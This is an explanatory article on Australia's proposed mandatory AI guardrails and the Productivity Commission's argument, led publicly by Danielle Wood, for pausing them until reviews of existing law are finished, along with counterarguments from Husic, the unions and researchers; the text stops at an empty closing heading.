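# Danielle Wood, the Productivity Commission and the dispute over mandatory AI guardrails in Australia

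## What the government proposed in 2024 and who argued over it

In September 2024 Australia's industry department proposed ten binding duties, which it called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that develop or use high-risk artificial intelligence. Eleven months later the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, urged ministers to pause the plan until they had found out how far existing law dealt with the harms from AI. Ed Husic, who had launched the proposal as industry minister, wanted binding rules to go ahead, as did the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) and many researchers and rights groups.

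Australia had no general AI law at the time. Businesses that used AI had to follow general laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, as well as sector laws such as those on medical devices and financial services. The government's AI ethics principles, published in 2019, were voluntary. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the government consulted the public, and in January 2024 it reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm. It then appointed a temporary expert group to advise on binding rules.

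In September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, which argued that existing law had gaps that AI made worse. Many statutes assume that a person makes the decision. Many bind the business that uses a system but not the company that built it. They also tend to apply after someone has been harmed, and the harm can be hard to prove when the system is opaque. The department proposed imposing duties before a product reaches people, as Australia already does with medicines. It borrowed heavily from the European Union's new AI law and from a bill then before the Canadian parliament.

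### The ten guardrails

The duties would have fallen on developers and deployers. A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, including inside its own business. One organisation can be both, and end users would have had no new duties. For any high-risk AI, developers and deployers would have had to:

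1. publish an account of who in the organisation answers for the system, what training staff receive and how the organisation will comply;
2. run a continuing process for finding and reducing risks, to communities as well as to individuals;
3. secure the system, and check the quality, origin and legality of its data;
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that a person can understand the system and step in, or at least review and reverse its decisions;
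6. tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with a machine, and make best efforts to mark AI-generated content;
7. give people whom the system harms a way to complain or contest the result;
8. share what they know about the system's data, limits and failures with other firms in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the guardrails, before the system goes on the market, and repeat it periodically.

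The department wanted to assign each task to whoever could best control the risk, so deployers would have handled complaints and developers would have tested the model itself. Developers of general-purpose AI, meaning models with many different uses, would also have had to attack their own models to draw out dangerous capabilities, and to tell the government when they trained large, state-of-the-art models that might have such capabilities.

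The department had not decided whether developers could carry out the conformity assessment themselves or would need a third party or a regulator to do it. A company's check on its own product costs less than an outsider's but is less convincing. Reporters at the launch also asked about fines and a start date, and Husic deferred both questions (*Press conference on AI guardrails policy*).

On the same day, 5 September 2024, the department published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which also has ten items and is easy to confuse with the proposal. *The 10 guardrails*, also from the department, explains that any organisation can adopt the standard, whatever the level of risk, and that it creates no new legal duties. Nine of its items closely match the proposed mandatory ones, but the department's *Introduction to the standard* describes the tenth as continuing engagement with the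 people a system affects, instead of a conformity assessment. Husic told businesses to start on the standard at once, citing an index in which around 80 per cent of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI but less than a third followed best practice. In his launch statement, *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024), he promised business certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails". This went further than the department, which said it was considering options. In October 2025 the department condensed the standard into six practices.

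### What counted as high-risk

Most AI would have escaped the guardrails. The department named parcel delivery, weather monitoring and traffic management as uses that should carry on unimpeded.

For uses that an organisation can foresee, the department proposed a set of principles. An organisation would have had to consider whether its system might damage:

- a person's human rights;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
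- a person's legal position, or something of similar weight such as access to housing or finance;
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law.

It would then have considered how severe and widespread the damage could be, taking into account its likelihood, the number of people exposed and any existing safeguards. Software that decides whether an applicant suits a job would count as high-risk, but using face recognition to unlock a phone or software to fill in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not.

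The European Union and Canada had instead drawn up lists of high-risk uses. A list is easier to follow, but it can include harmless uses and miss new ones. Principles avoid those problems but leave each organisation to judge whether its own uses are high-risk. The department asked respondents which approach they preferred.

The department treated general-purpose AI separately because nobody can foresee everything that people will do with it. It looked at what a model could do, whatever its intended use. It did not make clear which models it meant to cover. In one passage it confined the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but in another it proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. It then asked in its consultation questions whether to draw the line by computing power, with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as possible thresholds, or on the advice of a scientific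 panel. If the guardrails applied to all general-purpose models, the duties would have covered even modest ones that anyone can download, whereas limiting them to advanced models would have affected only a small number of companies, nearly all of them overseas.

### Three ways to make the duties law

The guardrails still needed a legal vehicle, and the department offered three.

The government could amend existing laws sector by sector. Each agency would review its own statutes and add any missing guardrails, which existing regulators would enforce. Businesses know these laws, and a firm that works in one sector would face little duplication. But the department expected that agencies would define AI differently and move at different speeds, and it thought some regulators might not act because they lacked money or expertise. Duties that apply before a product is sold could be added only to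 regimes that already allow them, such as the one for therapeutic goods.

A framework law would define high-risk AI and set out the guardrails in one statute. Those provisions would bind nobody until other laws referred to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing penalties. The whole economy would use the same definitions, but the framework would have the limits of every law it relied on, so it might not cover developers.

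An AI Act would be a single law for the whole economy, enforceable on its own terms. An independent AI regulator would oversee it, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. It could reach developers directly and impose duties before sale in every sector. The department acknowledged the risk of overlapping obligations and of regulators getting in each other's way. It suggested that a sector's own law should prevail wherever that law already met the standard. The model was the Canadian bill, which left out medical devices for this reason. (That bill lapsed in January 2025, before parliament had passed it.)

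At the launch, Husic gave hiring as his example of high-risk AI. A software company might, for instance, sell a supermarket chain a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Such tools can be biased. The department pointed to Amazon, which had scrapped a hiring program that favoured men.

The guardrails would have required the software company to check its training data for bias and test how the tool treated different groups of applicants. The company would also have had to give recruiters a way to overrule the tool, explain the tool's limits to the supermarket and complete a conformity assessment before the tool went into use. The supermarket would have had to name and train the people overseeing the tool, tell applicants that AI played a part in the decision, give rejected applicants a way to contest it, and report adverse incidents to the software company. If the supermarket had retrained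 the tool on its own hiring records, it might have needed a new assessment.

The department did not apply its three options to this case, but the way each would have worked largely determines the outcome. Under the sector-by-sector approach, the government would have had to write the duties into discrimination, employment and privacy law. Those statutes mainly govern what an employer does, so they could easily have covered the supermarket, but extending them to the software company would have been hard. None of them requires anything like the approval a medicine needs before sale, so the conformity assessment would have had no obvious place in them. A framework law would have set the definitions, but it would not have helped a rejected applicant until parliament amended a law such as the Fair Work Act to apply the duties. Under an AI Act, both companies would have owed the duties directly,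 and the AI regulator could have pursued either. The supermarket would have had to deal with that regulator as well as those for workplaces, privacy and discrimination.

### The parties

The Productivity Commission does research and advises the government, but ministers make the decisions and can ignore its recommendations. An Act of Parliament protects its independence. Danielle Wood, an economist who previously ran the Grattan Institute, a think tank, has chaired the Commission since November 2023. She argued its position on AI in public, and news coverage often attached the position to her name, but Commissioners Stephen King and Julie Abramson ran the inquiry behind it. They are the only commissioners listed in the interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), and they signed the letter that delivered the final report to the Treasurer in December 2025.

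The Commission's argument relies on some technical terms, which the hiring tool can illustrate. A technology-neutral rule applies to a harm or activity whatever technology is involved. For example, a ban on rejecting applicants because of their sex binds both a manager reading CVs by hand and a company using software. The guardrails were AI-specific, meaning that they would have applied because AI was in use. An outcomes-based rule, such as "do not discriminate in hiring", sets the result but leaves the method open. A requirement to keep certain records and complete a certain assessment is therefore not outcomes-based.

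A gap analysis is a review of an existing law to find where it fails to cover harms involving AI. Several such reviews were already under way when Husic launched the guardrails. The 2024–25 budget had set aside $4.2 million to clarify and strengthen existing laws, with reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law. The department planned to do this work alongside the guardrails, but the Commission wanted it done first, and much of the dispute is about that order.

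Husic, a Labor MP, was minister for industry and science from June 2022 to May 2025, and he kept arguing for an AI Act after he lost the post. The ACTU, the national body for Australia's unions, also wanted binding rules. It wanted employers to reach enforceable "AI Implementation Agreements" with their staff before bringing AI into a workplace.

### From the consultation to the interim report

The consultation lasted four weeks and closed on 4 October 2024. In *Taking responsibility*, a law firm's briefing, Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) counted 275 published submissions by 17 October. In its own submission, *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the Productivity Commission ruled out an AI Act but left room for either of the other two options, so its opposition predates the inquiry by some months.

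The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which like the Commission can only make recommendations, took the opposite view. On 26 November 2024 it recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI, in line with the department's option of a single Act. It also recommended supplementing the principles with a list of high-risk uses that explicitly included general-purpose models.

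On 13 December 2024 the Commission received a request from the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, for five inquiries into raising productivity, including one on data and digital technology. In the terms of reference, Chalmers asked the Commission to identify priority reforms but did not mention AI or guardrails. The Commission chose AI regulation as one of its subjects.

The government had not picked an option or introduced a bill by the May 2025 election. Labor won, but Husic lost his place in the ministry in the bargaining among party factions that followed. His term ended on 12 May, and the new industry minister, Tim Ayres, took over responsibility for the guardrails.

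The Productivity Commission released its interim report on 5 August 2025. King and Abramson recommended that the government pause all steps to mandate the guardrails until it had completed the gap analyses. They wrote that even then, the government should apply the guardrails only to harms that neither existing frameworks nor new technology-neutral rules could deal with.

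## The Productivity Commission's case for relying on existing law first

The call for a pause followed from a method for regulating AI that the Commission had published in January 2024, eight months before the department proposed the guardrails. The method centres on a preference for technology-neutral rules. If parliament wrote a hiring rule that covered only software, applicants rejected by managers would have less protection. An employer might also keep a biased manager to avoid the paperwork, even if the software would have been fairer. Parliament would also have to rewrite the rule when the technology changed.

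The Commission's other main concern is the economic cost of a new AI statute. Businesses and courts already know consumer law, discrimination law and negligence, whereas judges would have to settle the meaning of a new statute case by case. In the meantime, some firms would put off using AI that could raise their output or improve their services. If the government waits, it can still legislate for AI once it knows which harms existing law does not cover.

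### How the position moved

In its October 2024 submission, the Productivity Commission rejected only the AI Act, which it expected to create overlaps between regulators. It also doubted that a ruling about AI in competition law would apply neatly to health care. It saw more merit in amending laws sector by sector, but thought the government could consider a framework law if that proved more consistent and easier to amend. The department was concerned that regulators were poorly resourced, and the Commission replied that governments control those resources. For general-purpose models, it advised waiting to see which harms emerged.

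The pause the Productivity Commission sought in August 2025 covered all three routes. The Commission already described AI-specific regulation as a "last resort", for use only where agencies could not adapt existing law sufficiently and technology-neutral rules were not feasible.

The final report, dated 10 December 2025, became public on 19 December, according to the law firm Mallesons' briefing *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*. By then the government had moved away from the guardrails in its National AI Plan, so there was no longer a proposal to pause. The Productivity Commission kept the "last resort" wording and explicitly applied it to the guardrails and the European Union's AI law. But it relaxed one condition from the August version, which left slightly more room for narrow AI rules. AI-specific rules could now qualify even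 where a technology-neutral rule was feasible, if that rule would not reduce the risk enough.

### The test, step by step

An agency applying the test begins by comparing AI with what would happen without it. The Productivity Commission wrote in its submission that a self-driving car should be compared with a competent, licensed human driver. Even a car that drove better than people would look dangerous if the comparison were a world with no road deaths. A diagnostic tool in a remote town may make mistakes and still be better than the care available without it. The agency also has to consider the scale of possible harm as well as its likelihood, because a software fault is present in every car that runs the software, whereas a careless driver endangers only the people nearby.

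If AI does add risk, the agency checks whether existing law already deals with it, perhaps with clearer guidance or stronger enforcement. If the law falls short, the agency looks for an amendment. For example, reviews of consumer law and medical device law both found that the definition of "manufacturer" might need to change to fit AI products. Where the law clearly applies but AI makes breaches more common, the government might raise penalties or give the regulator more money.

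The government considers a new law only if amendments cannot close the gap. Any new law should do more good than harm and be technology-neutral, with AI-specific law as the last resort.

The Commission's example is sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people. Making them used to be difficult and costly, so they were uncommon and the law had not dealt with them. AI made them very cheap to produce and they spread online, which made both the added risk and the gap in the law clear. Parliament closed the gap in 2024 without needing an AI-specific law, by amending the Commonwealth Criminal Code to make it an offence to share sexual images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or fake. The Commission describes the offence as technology-neutral, because it applies whatever software someone used, and outcomes-based, because it targets the sharing itself.

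This is a favourable case for the test because the person who shares the image has plainly done wrong, and a prosecutor does not need to know how the software works. The offence applies only after someone has shared an image and puts no duty on the company that supplied the software.

The Commission accepts that some products need rules of their own. A car model must meet the Australian Design Rules before anyone can import it, because the government judged that technology-neutral law could not do enough about defective designs. The guardrails the department wanted for AI were similar, since they would also have required a check before a product went on the market. The Commission does not rule out such checks, but it wants the government to show that a particular use of AI needs them instead of imposing them on all high-risk AI at once.

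### Objections to the guardrails

The Commission thought the guardrails were reasonable as voluntary guidance, and it noted that larger organisations such as Microsoft, Telstra and the Commonwealth Bank already followed similar practices. It objected to making them compulsory, giving two reasons in August 2025 and three by December.

The Productivity Commission's main objection was that the department had ignored the role of existing law. The guardrails would have applied to every high-risk use, including those that current law or a new technology-neutral law could handle. The best evidence comes from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices. It compared the ten guardrails with its own rules and found close parallels for all of them. The Commission argued in its interim report that the maker of an AI medical device would have had to prove the same things twice,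 with no change in outcomes.

But medical devices are regulated more tightly than most products. Software that ranks job applicants needs no approval before sale, so the guardrails would have added new requirements there. And under an AI Act, the exemption the department had suggested for well-regulated sectors would have spared the device maker most of the duplication.

The Commission also objected to classing general-purpose models as high-risk once they passed a technical threshold. It warned that this could cover common chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, regardless of how well existing law dealt with their uses. The department had made this criticism possible by leaving the threshold undecided.

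In December, the Productivity Commission added the objection that the guardrails regulated processes instead of outcomes. A company can test its system, keep records and write a risk plan, and still release something harmful. Yet the medical-device rules that the Commission cites against the guardrails contain similar requirements, so process rules cannot be wrong in themselves. The objection is strongest where the law already bans the harm and victims can enforce the ban. Where people cannot easily discover that software has harmed them, a duty to test it beforehand may be more useful.

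Business and industry groups generally wanted to delay mandatory rules until the reviews were complete. They included the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council of Australia, the Minerals Council of Australia, the Australian Information Industry Association and the Medical Software Industry Association. Amazon, National Australia Bank and the retail group Wesfarmers took the same view. The Australian Information Industry Association told the Commission that the unfinished process had created a "wait-and-see" effect and was discouraging investment.

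But some of the firms that complained about uncertainty were not asking for fewer rules. MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted a timetable and clearer definitions. Montu, a health care company, feared overreach but also warned that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". A definite decision either way might have helped them.

### Whether AI's risks are new

In *Growth mindset*, a speech to the National Press Club on 18 August 2025, the day before a government roundtable on economic reform, Wood (2025) said that "the risks posed by AI are mainly existing risks". AI might make it cheaper, easier and faster to do harm, but she said existing frameworks already covered most of the harms, from unsafe products to discrimination and fraud. She wanted agencies to find and fix the gaps urgently, which she preferred to broad new regulation.

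Gradient Institute, a nonprofit Australian research body, challenged this reasoning most directly in its submission *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025). It pointed out that the Commission could have made the same recommendations about a new form of transport. Those recommendations would work for a technology that changed gradually, that regulators could understand and whose risks they could manage one use at a time.

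The institute argued that the most advanced general-purpose AI does not fit that description. It relied on the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a scientific review that the Commission had also cited for its list of harms. According to the report, future progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid", and even developers "understand little about how their models operate internally". People also keep finding unexpected uses for these models, so a review of known uses can quickly go out of date.

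This is a strong argument against relying on a single round of reviews. It is a weaker argument against the principle that law should target harms, since a ban on discrimination still applies as models become more capable. The Gradient Institute also did not conclude that the guardrails should go ahead. It said the most urgent need was "not necessarily" broad mandatory rules but a national body to study AI and advise the government. The Productivity Commission went some way towards this in its final report. It described gap analysis as part of a regular review of existing laws, and expected the government's new AI Safety Institute to help agencies with the work.

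### What the $116 billion means

Wood also told the Press Club that AI could add $116 billion to economic activity, equivalent to $4,300 a year for each Australian. The calculation starts with multifactor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In the studies that the Productivity Commission reviewed, estimates of the gain from AI ranged from 0.5% to 13% over ten years. The Commission considered a gain of at least 2.3% likely. It reached that figure by taking the lowest estimate, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and changing two of its assumptions.

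| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Resulting share of economic activity | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the whole economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of whether firms could profitably automate visual tasks with their own systems at 2022 computing prices. The Commission expected computing to get cheaper and many firms to buy ready-made products. It assumed that half of adoption would involve custom systems, profitable for 50% of tasks, and half ready-made ones, profitable for 90%, which gives an average of 70%.

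Both estimates assume that AI saves 21.5% of the labour in an affected task. Acemoglu counted only the labour, while the Commission assumed that in half of cases AI would also save capital, such as laptops and office space. The change to adoption triples the estimate, while the larger gain per task adds a little over 40%.

The Commission converted a 2.3% gain in multifactor productivity into a labour productivity gain of about 4.3% by dividing it by 0.53, labour's share of national income. The labour productivity gain is larger because firms invest more when technology makes their capital more productive, which gives each worker more capital to work with. Australia's GDP was $2.67 trillion in 2023–24, and 4.3% of that is roughly $116 billion. The final report gives this as $4,400 a person, slightly above the figure in Wood's speech.

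The $116 billion is therefore the extra output in a single year, once the whole gain has arrived. When it announced the interim report, the Productivity Commission said AI would add the money "over the next decade", which sounds like a ten-year total. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, read it that way. Wood described the gain per person as $4,300 a year "over that period", which could suggest that people would have the full amount from the start. If the gain built up in equal steps over ten years, the extra output would total about $640 billion, and income per person would be $4,300 higher only in the tenth year.

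The calculation does not measure the cost of the guardrails. In its modelling appendix, the Productivity Commission says it could not directly estimate the effects of AI reforms, and it instead offers AI's whole contribution as a benchmark. To cost the guardrails, it would have needed to know how much AI use they would prevent or delay. If they had cut the gain by a tenth, the loss would have been nearly $12 billion a year, compared with just over $1 billion for a cut of a hundredth. The Commission gives no basis for choosing between such figures.

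Davis, Sacher and Santow, of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, complained that the Commission had put a dollar value on AI's benefits but not on its harms. Australians lost more than $2 billion to scams in 2024. Based on reports of AI's role in the rise since then, they suggested that it could be adding about $500 million a year. They also cited Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The government expected it to save $1.7 billion, but payouts to the people affected reached $2.4 billion.

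Neither example shows what losses the guardrails would have prevented. Scammers would have ignored them, and Robodebt, as the three researchers acknowledged, used a crude formula rather than AI. But the researchers are right that an account of AI's net effect must include losses as well as gains.

They also doubted the size of the gains. Among other studies, they cited research on 25,000 workers in Denmark that found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, and a Massachusetts Institute of Technology finding that 95% of organisations adopting generative AI had seen no return. Those results are weak evidence against a ten-year forecast because they cover early tools and early attempts to use them. The Commission's evidence on time savings is limited in a similar way, since most of it comes from older models. The Commission expects the savings to grow as AI improves, in which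 case its 2.3% forecast would be too low.

They also objected that an average of $4,300 does not show who gains. A worker who loses a job to AI will not benefit as much as a shareholder in the company that replaced them, and women hold many of the administrative jobs most at risk. Many people could be worse off even if the total is correct.

### Evidence from overseas

Wood said that broad technology regulation had reduced innovation, digital jobs and investment overseas. The Commission's main evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. After it took effect, firms in Europe cut the data they stored by 26% and investment in technology ventures fell by 24%, both relative to the United States. A separate study found that the number of new apps entering the global market halved.

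The Productivity Commission acknowledges some limits to these studies. Most cover a short period, and the effects may have faded as firms adapted. Changes in market concentration may explain part of the decline. But the law also affected many American firms, so comparing them with European firms may understate its impact.

The studies are good evidence that a broad and expensive law can discourage investment, but their findings do not apply easily to the guardrails. The privacy law covers almost any organisation that handles personal data in Europe, while the guardrails would not have covered most uses of AI. The privacy law also applies regardless of the technology used, so the studies cannot show that technology-specific rules do more damage than neutral ones. Some of the fall in data storage may be a success, since the law aims to limit how much personal data companies keep. Europe's AI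 law would be a closer comparison, but its rules for high-risk systems had not begun to apply when the Commission reported.

Davis and colleagues objected that the Commission had left out the harms that the privacy law had probably prevented. This criticism is fair because the evidence covered only the law's drawbacks. But they went too far in claiming that there was little, if any, evidence that such laws stifle innovation, because several of these studies found that they do.

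The Commission also argued that Australia should generally follow international rules on AI, because it imports much of the technology and its own developers want to sell abroad. In August 2025 it called AI-specific regulation "relatively rare globally". For the final report it reviewed all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It found that jurisdictions with 49% of the group's output had passed no AI-specific law, those with 16% had narrow laws, such as Japan's, which has no penalties, and those with 35% had broad ones.

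Weighting by output gives the United States a very large influence on the result. Without that weighting, broad AI laws were not rare, since 23 of the 38 countries had them. But 22 of the 23 are European Union members that share a single law (the other is South Korea), so the Commission was right that there was no international consensus to follow. Davis and colleagues thought this was a reason for Australia to write its own rules. They argued that because the United States and Europe were taking different paths, Australians could not assume that protections adopted elsewhere would benefit them.

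## The case for mandatory guardrails

Supporters of binding rules agreed that Australia should not wait for a full set of legal reviews, but they did not all want the same law. Husic wanted a single AI Act. The ACTU did too, and it also wanted each employer to reach an agreement with its staff before introducing any new AI. Davis and colleagues, at the Human Technology Institute, preferred a framework law and thought detailed rules like Europe's would become outdated too quickly. Another research centre wanted a general AI law mainly because it doubted existing laws would work without one.

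### Husic's case for rules in advance

At the launch in September 2024, Husic said the public could see AI's benefits but wanted protection "if things go off the rails". He called it "fanciful" to think the government did not need to act. He also hoped the guardrails would make the government's own work more consistent. By his count, about a dozen laws in different portfolios already had some bearing on AI, and his colleagues were separately considering deepfakes, copyright, employment law and health care.

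Husic said governments around the world recognised that they needed "some sort of enforceable framework". Davis and colleagues gave two examples that support him. In 2025 the national auditor found that the Australian Taxation Office was running 43 AI models and had not completed a data ethics assessment for 74% of them. Meta told the Australian Parliament that it let European users keep their personal data out of AI training but did not offer Australians the same choice, because no Australian law required it. The Meta case shows that a company may hold back a protection it already provides elsewhere until a government compels it. But a stronger privacy law could fix that without AI-specific rules.

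Husic had left all three legal options open as minister, but on the backbench he argued for an Act. At the Australian Financial Review's AI Summit in 2025 he described the existing rules as a "Swiss cheese landscape", according to Information Age's *Ayres urges Australia to lean in to AI*. He said an umbrella Act would encourage people to think ahead about risks, and he feared that without one "we'll be making it up as we go along". InnovationAus's *Treasury hard heads holding back tech sector* reported that Husic doubted the Act would come in that term of parliament.

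He backed an AI Act again in the days before the interim report, as Evans (2025) reported in *Productivity Commission says government must pause plan for 'mandatory guardrails' on AI*. After the report came out, he told Sakkal (2025), in *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation*, that it took "exceptionally confident logic" to reject an economy-wide approach to a technology that would affect every part of the economy. After nearly two years of consultation, he had concluded that "it's better to get a solid framework up front". He said the alternative was a "Whac-A-Mole regulatory approach" that the government would have to keep correcting.

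AI's wide use does not by itself justify a single Act, since computers spread through every industry without a general computer law. Husic's point about timing is stronger, because the deepfake offence, which the Commission treats as a model, came after people had already used cheap software to spread the images. A duty to check for likely misuse before release might have led some suppliers to block it, but would have had little effect on suppliers who ignore Australian law.

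Husic's own party was divided. Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a Labor senator who had researched the use of AI to diagnose disease, told Sakkal that she was "trenchantly opposed" to his model because it would hold back a local AI industry. Other opponents argued that an Australian Act would achieve little because the major AI companies are all overseas. That objection overlooks the businesses that deploy AI. A supermarket that uses a hiring tool is subject to Australian law wherever the software comes from, and Australia already sets design rules for imported cars. The objection is stronger against the duties on developers of general-purpose models, because Australia could enforce those duties only if the developers wanted to keep selling there.

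Husic later explained the government's retreat by saying that "we blinked in the face of Donald Trump" (ABC News, 2026).

### What the unions wanted

The ACTU's *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025), released a week before the interim report, proposed that employers should have to reach an AI Implementation Agreement with their workforce before introducing new AI. Each agreement would include guarantees on job security, retraining, privacy and openness about how the employer used AI. A National AI Authority and a national AI Act would back the agreements. Joseph Mitchell, the ACTU's assistant secretary, said companies without an agreement should not be eligible for government contracts or research incentives.

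The guardrails would have protected anyone affected by a high-risk AI system. The unions' agreements would have covered new AI at any level of risk, but only for the benefit of an employer's existing staff. An agreement would have given a payroll clerk a say when the employer wanted to automate the clerk's work, which none of the ten guardrails offered, but it would not have helped a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool.

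Mitchell argued that good employers already consulted their staff and that the agreements would protect those employers by holding others to the same standard. He also thought workers would be "all in" on AI if they knew they would not lose their jobs to it.

Employers saw the ACTU's plan as a threat to their right to manage. The ACTU described the plan both as a duty to consult and as a duty to reach agreement. An employer that has to consult can listen and then go ahead, but one that needs an agreement may have to stop if its staff refuse. Ai Group, an employers' association, replied that employers "must not be unreasonably prevented" from deciding how and when to adopt AI, as HRD reported in *Ai Group critical of union push for AI agreements*. The Minerals Council of Australia, a mining lobby group, warned in *Proposals to use AI to expand union control in the workplace* (2025) that unions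 were seeking a power of veto. The ACTU's announcement gave employers reason to worry, because it did not explain how to resolve a deadlock.

The unions attacked the interim report as soon as it appeared. The ACTU's *PC Report proposes to sell out Australian workers and their industries* (2025) accused the Commission of swallowing the arguments of multinational technology companies "hook, line and sinker" and of having no plan to train workers or share the gains fairly. "AI itself will not deliver productivity growth," Mitchell said. He argued that growth would come from workers using AI skilfully, with proper training, support and pay. The *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) from MEAA, the media and arts union, added that higher productivity does not automatically raise real wages.

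Some of this was unfair. The Productivity Commission accepted that the government might need to help displaced workers retrain, and it was running a separate inquiry into workforce skills. The ACTU also objected at length to a possible copyright exception for AI training, which the Commission decided in December 2025 not to recommend for now.

The claim that consultation makes AI more productive is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Davis and colleagues, who made the same claim, listed four large benefits for organisations that engage their workers on AI. Their footnotes do not bear the list out:

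- The "5.9 times more financial benefit" compares organisations whose employees personally get value from AI with organisations whose employees do not. It measures how likely a significant benefit is, not how large.
- The "2.1 times greater return on investment" is what companies expect to earn if they concentrate on a few uses of AI and pursue them in depth.
- The other two figures measure feelings. One is about whether employees who feel heard also feel able to do their best work, and the other is about how comfortable people are with AI once their managers have explained a plan.

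None of the four compares the productivity of firms that did and did not consult their staff about AI. The researchers' examples are more persuasive. The Commonwealth Bank and the Swedish finance company Klarna both cut jobs in favour of AI and then reversed course. Staff who knew the work might have warned them, but two cases cannot show how often consultation would prevent such a mistake.

### Whether employers already have to consult

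The Productivity Commission pointed out that the law already requires consultation about major changes at work. Enterprise agreements set pay and conditions at particular employers, and section 205 of the Fair Work Act says each must include a clause requiring the employer to consult staff about major changes likely to affect them significantly. If an agreement lacks one, the law adds a standard clause. Modern awards, which set minimum conditions across industries and occupations, all contain similar clauses. According to HR Leader, major changes include redundancies, restructures and changes to hours or duties.

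The ACTU told the inquiry that section 205 was not enough for AI. The United Workers Union agreed, while employers' groups said it was enough. The Commission recorded the disagreement without ruling on it.

One of the unions' two good points is that nobody can be sure when the duty applies. *Chapter 5* of a report by an Australian House of Representatives committee describes it as unsettled whether introducing AI counts as a major change under the Act. For example, an employer might install software that monitors how fast people work and argue that their jobs have stayed the same.

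Consultation can also come too late. The ACTU's *AI*, a warning to employers, describes the basic duty as consulting workers once an employer has decided to adopt AI that is likely to change their jobs. Many union-negotiated agreements go further and require consultation before the decision. Without such a clause, a warehouse could sign a contract for monitoring software before consulting staff. They might still influence the training and rosters, but would have little chance of stopping the purchase.

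Under the existing duties, therefore, employers cannot lawfully introduce job-changing AI without telling their staff, but the complaints about scope and timing remain. Parliament could fix both problems without mentioning AI, by defining a major change more clearly and requiring consultation before the employer decides, whether the change involves software, machinery or a new shift pattern. That would suit the Commission's preference for technology-neutral law. The Minerals Council of Australia feared such amendments, warning that even fairly minor ones to the Fair Work Act could deliver the unions' agenda and that their effect on union power would extend well beyond AI. The unions' evidence makes a reasonable case for amending workplace law but a weaker one for agreements that apply only to AI.

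### Reviews and guardrails at the same time

Davis and colleagues accepted much of the Commission's method. They also wanted gap analyses and thought new law should be technology-neutral by default, but they objected to delaying the guardrails.

They argued that a review of all Australian law would be "Herculean" and unnecessary. It was already largely clear where the law needed work, so they proposed a quick review of the areas where AI posed the greatest risks. The government could immediately act on recommendations it already had, such as those from the Privacy Act review and the Robodebt royal commission, which had proposed a framework for automated government decisions. Reviews of consumer, discrimination, employment and online safety law could continue while the department drafted the guardrails, so that the reviews and the drafting informed each other.

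The guardrails would be a framework law with default definitions and duties that other statutes could depart from. Developers and deployers would have to take reasonable steps to reduce risk. If someone used AI to make a decision they were responsible for, the law would presume they were liable for its effects unless they could show otherwise.

They also thought delay was risky. If a scandal came first, the government would legislate in a hurry, as they said it had after crises in cybersecurity and social media. Without national rules, state governments might make inconsistent rules of their own. New South Wales and Victoria were already reforming their workplace surveillance laws.

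Alex Antic of UNSW Canberra took a similar view in *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (The Policymaker, 2025), writing that gap analyses should "inform and refine guardrails, not postpone them". Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, pointed out that the government's consultation had already found existing laws inadequate. That finding could justify starting work on a new law, but it was too broad for a drafter to work out from it which sections of which Acts to change.

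The Productivity Commission replied that the department had designed its 2024 proposal without the gap analyses, so it was unclear how the guardrails would fit with other laws or whether they would duplicate them. The Commission thought these reviews had to be done before any AI-specific law was designed.

This is a good reply to the 2024 proposal but not to the plan from Davis and colleagues, in which the reviews would have informed the drafting. By December 2025 the Treasury, the health department and the Therapeutic Goods Administration had all finished reviews that a drafter could have used. If a later review had found duplication, parliament could have let the sector's own law override the framework's default.

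The Commission's case for delay is stronger for the most expensive duties. Once companies have paid for conformity assessments and hired staff to manage them, they cannot recover that money if a review finds the assessments unnecessary. The case is weaker for a duty to tell people that AI helped to make a decision about them, which costs little and is easy to change. The Commission also set no deadline for the reviews. It wanted agencies to finish "as soon as possible" but expected them to keep reviewing their laws as AI developed, so the guardrails could have been delayed indefinitely.

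The two sides were closer on the harm done by regulatory uncertainty than they sounded. Davis and colleagues drew on forthcoming research by their institute and the e61 Institute, an economic research body. It found that unclear rules discourage firms from making AI investments that are large and hard to reverse. But it also found that the best approach for productivity was to rely on current law first and depart from it only where it failed, which the Commission could have cited in support of its own position.

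### Opaque systems and liability

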